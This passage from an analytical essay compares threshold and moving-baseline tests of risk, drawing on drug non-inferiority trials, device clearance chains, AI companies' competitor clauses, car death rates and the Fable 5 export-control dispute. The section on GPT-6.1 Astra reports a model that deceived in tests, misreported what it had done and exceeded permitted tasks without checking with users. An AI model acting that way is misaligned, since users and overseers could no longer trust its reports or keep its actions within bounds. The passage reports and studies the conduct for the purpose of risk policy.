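The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. In Anthropic's trial the control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score with the model would have given a ratio of only 4. If the control group scores zero, the ratio is undefined.

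A trial usually covers part of an attack, and a model's effects on the different parts can combine in different ways. If an attack has five independent steps and a model multiplies the chance of success at each one by 1.4, the chance of completing all five rises by a factor of 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. But if one step remains impossible, for instance because the attacker can't buy the materials, the overall chance stays at zero no matter how much the model helps with the rest.

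Uplift does not measure how many people will attempt an attack, and it reflects little of what happens after release. Volunteers in a trial may be less determined than a terrorist, but they often use a model without safeguards. The model released to the public refuses dangerous requests, and the company bans people who keep making them. A developer would need to estimate all these things to convert an uplift ratio into R1, as Murray and colleagues attempt for cyberattacks. Uplift is therefore better suited to the trigger in the first step of a framework than to the judgement on residual risk in the last.

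### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI publicly applied a limit on 28 September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking with the user.

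Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authority and telling users about its work.

A "bar" implies a threshold test, but the model would also have failed a baseline test. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports Jain's statement that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, and adds that nobody identified them. OpenAI has not published the score the model needed, so outsiders cannot tell whether that score was set independently of the older model or simply matched the older model's score.

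Astra had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* describes it as less likely to give up when a task became hard. OpenAI did not let this offset the shortfall. OpenAI judged each behaviour separately, much as the EU AI Act requires for each hazard.

The decision also went beyond OpenAI's published tiers for loss of control, most of which it calls exploratory. These tiers mostly describe a model's capabilities, and a model can misreport its work to an ordinary user without being able to evade every monitor or outperform human experts. OpenAI stopped the release more because of its unpublished standard for behaviour than because of its published capability thresholds.

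This is one case, and OpenAI both set the limit and applied it. But the company gave up a flagship product the day before its annual developer conference, which suggests the limit was more than a formality. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledged that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

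If only one company holds back a model, it may lose customers to those that don't. On 30 November OpenAI called on the leading developers to agree on shared limits, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Under its proposal, developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, starting with evidence that they can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. The proposal would also limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and this limit could rise as safeguards and people's own abilities improve.

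## How a moving baseline lets total risk rise

Without shared limits of the kind OpenAI proposed, a developer may compare each new model with those already in use, and every release can pass while total risk keeps rising. For example, if each new system is allowed to be up to 10% riskier than the last and developers add 9% each time, every system passes even though each is riskier than the one before.

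| Release | Risk (original system = 100) | Increase since the last release | Increase since the original | Moving baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 9% | 9% | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 119 | 9% | 19% | Pass | Fail |
| 5 | 154 | 9% | 54% | Pass | Fail |
| 10 | 237 | 9% | 137% | Pass | Fail |

After ten releases, risk is about 2.4 times what it was, and no release has failed. If R(n) is the risk from release n, the two rules are:

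- Moving baseline: R(n) ≤ 1.1 × R(n − 1)
- Fixed baseline: R(n) ≤ 1.1 × R(0)

The first rule limits how much each release can raise the risk, but not the number of releases, so the risk can reach 1.1ⁿ × R(0) after n releases.

The drift comes from the margin. If the margin were zero and measurement were perfect, risk under a moving baseline could only stay level or fall, and the test would become stricter whenever a safer system appeared. The French GAMAB principle aims for this steady improvement. A fixed baseline never becomes stricter in this way, so a moving baseline is better while systems are getting safer but worse while they are getting more dangerous.

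A margin also gives developers a reason to make changes in small steps. A release that adds 30% to the risk fails, but three successive releases that add 9% each all pass and raise the risk almost as much. Software companies can release as often as they like, so they can easily split one large change into several small ones. Small additions from different developers also add up. If ten companies each add 1% to total risk in a month, the total rises by about 10%, though each company can call its own addition small.

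### Non-inferiority trials

Medicine has the most experience with this problem. Once an effective drug exists, it is often unethical to give seriously ill patients a placebo, so researchers test a new drug against the existing one. Doctors might accept a slightly smaller benefit from the new drug if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. A non-inferiority trial tests whether any loss of benefit is smaller than a margin the researchers chose beforehand.

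The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains the usual method. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two treatments, and the new one passes only if the whole interval lies on the correct side of the margin. A treatment that is worse by exactly the margin then has a 2.5% chance of passing.

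The MASAI trial in Sweden used this method to test AI in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software sent some mammograms to one radiologist and others to two, and helped them detect cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years, and the margin was 20%.

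There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below the limit of 1.20, so the AI arrangement passed. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, versus 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44.2%.

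Because the confidence interval includes 1, the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, and the AI arrangement would have failed a strict baseline test at this level of confidence. The rule allowed a margin of 20%, but to pass, the AI arrangement needed a measured rate about 11% below that of the control group. If both groups had had the same rate, an interval of this width would have reached about 1.35, above the limit of 1.2, and the AI arrangement would have failed.

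MASAI is also reassuring because its baseline was ordinary screening by two radiologists, not an earlier AI product. If hospitals instead judged each later product against the one before, with the same 20% margin and no allowance for uncertainty, the permitted rate would rise from MASAI's 1.55 per 1,000 to 1.86 for the second product and 2.23 for the third. A third product at that limit would pass, even though its rate would exceed the 2.11 allowed by a 20% margin above the original human rate.

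### Biocreep

Medical statisticians call this gradual decline biocreep. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, describes how it happens. One trial finds drug B non-inferior to drug A, and another finds drug C non-inferior to drug B. Doctors then assume that C keeps much of the benefit that A had over a placebo, but nobody has compared C with A or a placebo.

In an example from the European Medicines Agency, drug A beats a placebo by 10 to 16 points, and drug B is allowed to be up to 4 points worse than A. Even if A's true benefit is only 10 points, B must still beat the placebo by at least 6. But if researchers use the same margin to compare C with B, and then D with C, C may beat the placebo by only 2 points, and D could be 2 points worse than the placebo.

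*A victim of its own progress* addresses this problem by tying the margin, at least in part, to the original placebo trials. The placebo then serves as a fixed baseline, much as the world before modern AI can for a new model. This approach works only if the older drug is still about as effective as it was in those trials, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. The assumption fails for an antibiotic when bacteria become resistant to it, and a new drug can then match the antibiotic while doing little good.

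Researchers disagree about how common biocreep is. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of trials and found it rare unless the constancy assumption failed. By contrast, Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, found that treatments that pass are often worse than the ones they are tested against. They took the margins from 174 real trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times, assuming that 69% of new treatments are worse than the old one. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were worse.

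The two findings are compatible because Everson-Stewart and Emerson looked for treatments no better than a placebo, whereas Gladstone and Vach counted any treatment even slightly worse than its comparator. The 56% also depends heavily on the assumption that 69% of new treatments were worse to begin with. If only half were, an average of 36% of those that passed would be worse. Both studies are simulations, so they identify conditions under which care could decline but don't establish that it has.

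Wide margins make a decline more likely. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* reviews cardiology trials and finds that those comparing different makers' stents or heart valves often had relative margins above 1.5, which would allow over 50% more bad outcomes. After two such steps, the rate of bad outcomes could more than double.

Careless work in a non-inferiority trial can also help a worse treatment pass, because it makes the two treatments look more alike. That is the result the company wants, so it has less reason to be careful than in an ordinary trial, where sloppy work tends to hide a real benefit. If 10% of participants end up taking the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. AI developers have the same problem when they compare a new model with an old one,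 because a test too weak to reveal the new model's abilities will make the two look equally safe.

### Chains of equivalent medical devices

Medical devices in the United States can form much longer chains through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an older one, called the predicate, to establish "substantial equivalence". The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that equivalence supports only the conclusion that the new device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If the predicate is dangerous or ineffective, the new device may be too. The paper cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a predicate that has been recalled.

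*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced these chains for 77 meshes that regulators cleared between 2013 and 2015. The median mesh had 33 ancestors across about seven generations, and one had 165. If each generation were 5% riskier than the last, a difference that few studies could detect, the seventh would be about 40% riskier than the original. Nobody has shown that this happened, but comparing each mesh with its immediate predecessors would not have revealed it.

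Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 96.2% of the 1,614 AI device authorisations on the US Food and Drug Administration's list up to June 2026 used this route, 510(k) clearance. Only 40 came through De Novo, the route for new kinds of low-to-moderate-risk device with no predicate. Of these 40, 22 created product categories in which regulators later cleared another 181 devices, so one review without a predicate can lead to many later clearances by comparison.

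The baseline also moves quickly. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that, for AI devices authorised in 2024, the median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years. At that pace, a new device could be five generations removed from an original ancestor that entered the market 11 years earlier. About two-thirds of the predicates used AI themselves, and 97.2% had come through the 510(k) route.

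A device's purpose can also change along the chain. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) examined devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 and found that more than a third descended from devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's tasks often changed from one generation to the next, which the study describes as a safety concern. A program that highlights a tumour and a program that decides which scans a doctor reads first can fail in different ways, so a good record for one is weak evidence about the other.

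The same study found that few recalls might have involved the AI parts of these devices. This is some evidence against a serious decline, but recalls depend on someone noticing a problem. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, researchers found that only three of 1,357 AI devices had been tested before authorisation on whether they improved patients' health. Only 29% of the public summaries in the 2024 group studied by Almarie and colleagues gave both the share of sick patients the device identifies and the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Many newer devices may well be better than their ancestors, but these records are not enough to tell.

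### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals

Frontier AI companies compare their models with rivals' models as well as with their own earlier ones. Williams and colleagues found that, of the 13 developers with published safety frameworks in October 2025, at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models when judging risk. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so when they measured what a model adds to existing tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had clauses that could let them relax their safeguards if a competitor had weaker ones.

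OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, has the most detailed conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with the dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards.
- It must judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

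In its 2025 clause, Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would be small in such a case. The company promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. The Frontier Model Forum adds that Anthropic would have kept more conservative safeguards than its rival. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence that September but kept a narrower clause on security.

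The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google had no such clause. All three companies added or widened one between October 2024 and April 2025.

On its own, the promise to stay more protective than a rival allows large increases in risk. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse its model, and a competitor's stop 80%. The company could lower its rate to 81% and still keep the promise, although 19 times as many attempts would succeed. If another developer then released an equally capable model whose safeguards stopped only 50%, the company could go down to 51%, because the least careful developer sets the minimum. OpenAI's second condition should prevent this if applied strictly, so most of the protection depends on how OpenAI defines a "meaningful" increase in risk.

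OpenAI would also have to know a good deal about its rival. Williams and colleagues divide the decision into three questions: whether the other model has crossed the capability threshold, whether its safeguards are equivalent, and whether relaxing one's own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Developers struggle to answer the first question even for their own models. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking ability in its own model, Astra. The second is hard to answer because competitors keep some safeguards secret, and others are hard to detect from a model's behaviour. A company also has a commercial motive to overestimate a rival's abilities and underestimate its safeguards, and either mistake may lead it to relax its own safeguards without good reason.

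### When a rival's weaker safeguards make no difference

Even with perfect information, relaxing safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues identify three:

1. **Awareness.** Attackers must already know that the riskier model exists and can help them. Williams and colleagues find this questionable, because many people try the best-known model first.
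2. **Easy switching.** Attackers must be able to move to the riskier model with little trouble. This is usually true of another chatbot, but running an open-weight model may require expensive hardware and some skill.
3. **No benefit from combining models.** Two poorly protected models together must be no more useful to an attacker than one. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because models have different strengths.

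Suppose 100 would-be attackers approach a well-protected model and it refuses them all. Seventy know of a weaker rival and switch to it, and the other 30 give up. If the company now drops its safeguards to match the rival's, it helps 30 people who would otherwise have had no help. The safeguards had kept 30 of the 100 attackers from getting help, fewer than the 100% refusal rate suggests. The harm increases further if some of the 70 use both models together.

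The argument is weaker for accidents, because people who get bad medical advice from a chatbot did not seek out the riskiest one. Suppose two companies have 100 million users each. With good safeguards, a model seriously harms one user in 10 million a year, and with poor ones it harms one in a million. If only one company has poor safeguards, the two models seriously harm 110 people a year. If the other company weakens its safeguards to match, the total rises to 200, even though neither model is worse than the worst one already on the market.

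The same reasoning fails for loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse.

Courts do not always accept the comparison either. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway from exposure at the other mines. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that recognised a danger and then weakened its safeguards might be in a worse position than the mine owners, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

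### The last developer's share

Critics object to marginal reasoning itself, as well as to its use by careless companies. Suppose a biology laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, then learns that another laboratory is just as careless. This does not excuse the first laboratory. Over a year, one laboratory has an 11% chance of causing a pandemic, and two have a 21% chance between them. Biosecurity experts sometimes reason that one more laboratory working with a familiar virus adds little risk, but Williams and colleagues note that, unlike frontier AI companies, such laboratories are under strict regulatory oversight.

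The critics also doubt that one AI company's share of the total risk is small. There are perhaps three to ten frontier developers, so if they contribute equally, each accounts for between a tenth and a third of it. If the total risk is a serious chance of human extinction, even a tenth of it is far too much.

The reply is that risks from different developers overlap, so the last developer may add much less to the total. Suppose each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and its AI has a 10% chance of being safe and preventing any later disaster. With n developers, the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

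| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 points to a total of about 89, but with eight billion people alive, that amounts to 230 million expected deaths. The three developers are also identical, so each can treat itself as the last and claim to add only 2.88 points. Those claims add up to less than 9 points, which leaves about 80 for which no company takes responsibility. A test applied to one company at a time cannot show that the whole risk would disappear if all three stopped, because the total hardly changes when only one stops.

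The result also depends on the very high probabilities in the example. If each of three developers instead had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97%, and the third developer would add 0.98 points, about a third of the total. The simple view would then be nearly correct. The overlap grows again if all developers use similar technology and the main uncertainty is whether that technology is safe at all, because their models would then tend to fail or succeed together. But another competitor may push the others to take more risks, which neither calculation includes.

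Some people who work at frontier companies would reply, as Anthropic does, that their work lowers the total risk. But the critics mainly object to a general rule that lets every company proceed because its own addition to the risk is small. A company that does lower the total risk doesn't need that rule to justify proceeding.

### What restraint by one company can achieve

The best defence of the competitor clauses is that a company acting alone may be unable to lower total risk. OpenAI says in its framework that a rival's unprotected model would raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. Safeguards cost money, slow down releases and sometimes block legitimate users, and they achieve very little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere for free. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a permanently fixed standard may be unsustainable for developers without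 industry-wide or international rules.

This defence is most convincing when the rival's model has open weights, is well known and is easy to run, since nobody can recall it and most attackers could switch to it. It is much less convincing for accidents and loss of control, where every risky model adds to the danger. Williams and colleagues point out that strict safeguards can also bring commercial benefits, because a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and a careful company will be better prepared for later regulation.

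A fixed baseline also has a drawback when the world has changed for other reasons. Suppose 10% of trained novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure in 2021. Better instruction videos and cheaper equipment have since raised this to 30% without any help from AI, and a new model would raise it to 31%. The increase from the 2021 baseline would be 21 percentage points, so the company would probably have to hold the model back. That would prevent only one point of the increase, and users would lose any benefits from the model.

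A fixed baseline can also be too lenient, as it was for the hospital with the better blood test. An evaluator can therefore compare a model with two baselines, one from an earlier date and one from the present. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may look safe against a post-AI baseline while total risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

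The last recommendation is the hardest to carry out, because nobody is responsible for total risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that even within one company, the rules for adding up different hazards are often missing or only implied. Across companies, someone would have to decide which models to restrict once total risk was too high, and the newest model would not necessarily be the most dangerous.

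The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual rise "risk creep". It suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as those already in use across the industry, and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. If every developer kept that commitment, safeguards would stop getting weaker. But total risk could still rise, because the same safeguards may leave more danger on a more capable model, and each additional model adds to the total.

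Evaluators could also update the baseline for everything except AI, as California's SB 53 already does for dangerous information. In the laboratory example, the videos and cheaper equipment would raise the baseline to 30%, so the new model would account for one percentage point. A rival's chatbot would not raise the baseline. But evaluators would have to estimate how well novices would do today without AI, which becomes harder every year as AI helps write the guides and design the equipment.

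## Where the two tests give different decisions

Keeping the baseline fixed stops the drift, but the two tests can still give different decisions. A system can exceed a limit even though it is safer than what came before it, or leave people worse off while staying within a limit. The table shows the four possible outcomes for invented systems. For the cars, the limit is 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, and the rate for human drivers is 1.10. For the chatbot, the limit is one death a year per million users.

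| | Baseline test accepts | Baseline test refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold test accepts** | A car with 0.25 deaths per 100 million miles | A chatbot that adds a new hazard and kills one user in ten million a year |
| **Threshold test refuses** | A car with 0.55 deaths per 100 million miles | A car with 1.30 deaths per 100 million miles |

The threshold test sets a limit of T, and the baseline test sets a limit of R0 + d. For any one hazard, the test with the lower limit is stricter, and a system that passes it also passes the other. The tests disagree only when R1 falls between the two limits, and then the system passes only the more lenient test. On the roads, R0 is well above T because human drivers kill many people, so the baseline test is more lenient. For a new hazard, R0 is zero, so the strict baseline test is harder to pass than any limit above zero.

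### Better than before but over the limit

The figure of 0.33 comes from the EU's indicative limit for automated driving, one death per 10 million hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, cars cover 300 million miles in that time, so the limit is equivalent to 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles.

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates that about 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. An automated car with a rate of 0.55 would halve that rate but still exceed the limit by about two-thirds. The rate for human drivers is more than three times the limit.

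If a regulator refused the car because of the limit, more people would die. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025. If the cars took over a tenth of that, they would kill about 1,830 people a year, while human drivers now kill about 3,660 over the same distance. The difference is about 1,830 deaths a year until a better car arrives.

Supporters of the limit can reply that a manufacturer with permission to sell has less reason to improve. Suppose that a manufacturer refused permission would produce a car that just meets the limit a year later, but with permission would have left the rate at 0.55 for good. The better car would save about 720 more lives a year, making up for the lives lost during the year's delay in about two and a half years. But that assumes the manufacturer would never have improved a car already on sale, which seems unlikely when competitors are improving theirs.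 For a system like this, which replaces a more dangerous one, the baseline test gives the better decision, perhaps with a deadline for meeting the limit.

Whether a car passes the hourly limit also depends on its speed. Converted to deaths per 100 million miles, the limit is 10 divided by the average speed in miles per hour, which gives 0.17 at 60 miles per hour and 0.67 at 15. The car with 0.55 deaths per 100 million miles would therefore fail at 60 miles per hour but pass in slow city traffic at 15, even with the same death rate per mile.

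The human rate is not known to two decimal places. NHTSA's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The National Safety Council, a US non-profit, estimates 1.12 for the same period in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. NHTSA counts only people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road, and a broader definition would give a higher rate. A car at 0.55 passes the baseline test on either figure, but a car at 1.05 would pass only on the council's. A full-year rate is a safer baseline than a half-year one, because in 2025 the rate was 1.05 in the first two quarters and 1.15 in the last two.

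Location makes a larger difference. In 2025 the human rate was 1.52 in Mississippi, 0.57 in Massachusetts and 0.47 in Rhode Island. If the automated car's rate were 0.55 everywhere, it would be much safer than human drivers in Mississippi, barely safer in Massachusetts and more dangerous in Rhode Island. Its actual rate would also vary with the roads, and Rhode Island's figure could be due in large part to chance, since the state had only 37 deaths. Still, a system that passes the test on a national average can fail it in some places.

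### Under the limit but worse than before

Suppose a company launches a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend, and 50 million people use it. It causes five additional deaths a year, or one per ten million users. The chatbot easily passes a limit of one in a million, but it fails any strict baseline test for this hazard because nobody died in this way before.

A limit per user also allows more deaths as the company grows:

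| Users | Deaths a year at the chatbot's rate | Deaths a year that the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 5 | 50 |
| 500 million | 50 | 500 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1,000 |

A thousand deaths a year among one product's billion users would be a scandal, even though each user's risk would be the same as with 50 deaths among 50 million. Regulators who care about both individual risk and total deaths could also cap the total. With a cap of 50 deaths a year, this chatbot would pass until it had 500 million users. The company would then have to make it safer before adding more users.

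If the five deaths are suicides, no one could detect them in national statistics. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* gives a US suicide rate of 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022. At that rate, about 7,100 of the 50 million users would die by suicide each year without the chatbot, and chance alone could easily change that number by more than 100 from one year to the next. The system fails the strict baseline test, but evaluators would learn this only by investigating individual deaths.

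The company might answer that its chatbot also saves lives. If it prevented eight other users' suicides, total deaths would fall by three, and the chatbot would pass a baseline test that adds the effects together but fail one applied to each hazard separately. The eight prevented suicides are even harder to identify than the five deaths, because they don't generate death reports. The company should need stronger evidence than thanks from its users to get credit for preventing them.

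### When the rate falls but the total rises

The automated taxis in the first section halved the injury rate but tripled travel, so total injuries rose by half. When travel triples, the rate has to fall by two-thirds to keep the total from rising. The death rate on US roads, for example, would have to fall from 1.10 to 0.37 per 100 million miles. At 30 miles per hour, the EU's limit is slightly stricter than that, so a car that met it would not increase total deaths even if travel tripled.

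Among human drivers, the death rate and the number of deaths have also moved slightly in opposite directions. By NHTSA's figures, the US death rate fell from 1.11 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025, while deaths rose from 36,355 to 36,640 because people drove more.

Risk per mile seems a fair measure for a passenger, because someone who can now visit her sister every week has chosen the extra trips and presumably values them. A pedestrian gets nothing from the extra traffic, and his risk depends on how many cars pass him as well as on how safe each one is. A regulator could reasonably use the per-mile rate for passengers and the total for everyone else.

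Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate these two quantities for AI in general. They estimate exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm to occur, and harm per unit of exposure, and then classify the trend:

- **Escalating:** harm per use is rising, and exposure is rising or steady.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising, but harm per use is falling or steady.
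- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling, but harm per use is rising or steady.
- **Receding:** harm per use is falling, and exposure is falling or steady.

The method helps distinguish a more dangerous product from a more popular one. But it would classify the taxis above as "mitigating", which Mengesha and colleagues take to suggest that safeguards are working, even though total injuries rise by half. To apply a baseline test to total harm, an evaluator would have to multiply the two quantities back together.

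### When the total falls but one group loses

In the earlier example, automated cars cut a city's road deaths from 100 to 70, but pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30. The cars pass a baseline test on total deaths but fail a separate one on pedestrian deaths. An acceptable-risk limit may not detect this increase. If the city has a million people and the limit for each group is 50 deaths a year, or 1 in 20,000 residents, human driving fails because it kills 80 vehicle occupants. The automated cars pass because they kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. They would fail on pedestrian deaths only if the limit were below 30.

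US road deaths also changed unevenly in 2025, although automation was not the cause. The total fell by 6.7% and pedestrian deaths by 8%, but cyclist deaths rose by 4%, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026). If a regulator tests enough groups separately, at least one is likely to look worse by chance. The regulator should therefore choose a few groups beforehand, starting with people who are exposed to the cars but don't ride in them.

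### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic argued over a model the company had already released, and their arguments largely followed the two tests. On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, and released Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

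On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, placed both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them without a licence, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Just Security notes that the government did not publish the order or its reasons. Reuters saw a copy, and iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

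The phrase "unacceptable risk" implies a threshold test, but Anthropic answered with a comparison. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that its safeguards made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models" and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. According to Nusca's *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (2026), more than 125 security leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, writing that people could reproduce the worrying results on GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders.

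Anthropic later tested this and found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic lists, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, Mythos 5. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed none of those abilities. If the first account is right, Fable 5 fails both tests, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. On Anthropic's account, Fable 5 passes a baseline test against current models, and the tests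 disagree only if the risk from those models is already unacceptable.

In that case, a consistent limit would have applied to the other models too. Yet the order left Anthropic's older models available, even though the company reported that those models could also do what had caused the alarm. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that US officials did ask OpenAI to restrict its newer GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests they were more concerned about the most capable models than about this one failure.

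That concern is the best argument for the government's position. Anthropic tested only the flaws in one report, so its comparison gives little evidence about what the next bypass might allow. The company expects someone to eventually find a bypass that works across a wide range of tasks. Suppose the chance of this within a year is 1%, and it would allow $50 billion of damage beyond what attackers could do with other public models. The expected marginal damage is then $500 million a year, even if the reported bypass added nothing to what attackers could already do.

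Anthropic's comparison was still good evidence on the narrower point. Williams and colleagues require that attackers know about the alternative model and can easily switch to it, and GPT-5.5 was well known and easy to use. Anthropic also argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would essentially halt all new releases if applied as a standard across the industry. That would follow if the government's standard allowed no bypasses, but the government didn't publish its standard, so outsiders couldn't check whether it did.

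Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", but he did not state a limit for those risks or compare them with anything. He said that the government makes its own assessments and that this kind of letter did not need review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

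The dispute ended without a ruling on which test should apply. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after officials evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Either test could have led to that decision, since the filter lowered both the absolute risk and the difference from other models.

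Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating such failures and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its four criteria are how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools (including weaker AI models), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion uses a moving baseline, so a bypass rated serious on it today could be rated minor a year later only because other models have caught up. A scale that governments use to decide when to act should therefore also include the absolute damage an attacker could do.

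### Chatbots and people in distress

The best-known figures on chatbots and suicide don't show whether a chatbot passes either test, whereas both sides in the Fable 5 dispute had a model to test. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. By February 2026 more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the 0.15% share had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

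That number is alarming, but it measures how many people were in distress while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. The share would be far higher among callers to a crisis hotline, but that wouldn't mean hotlines cause suicidal thoughts.

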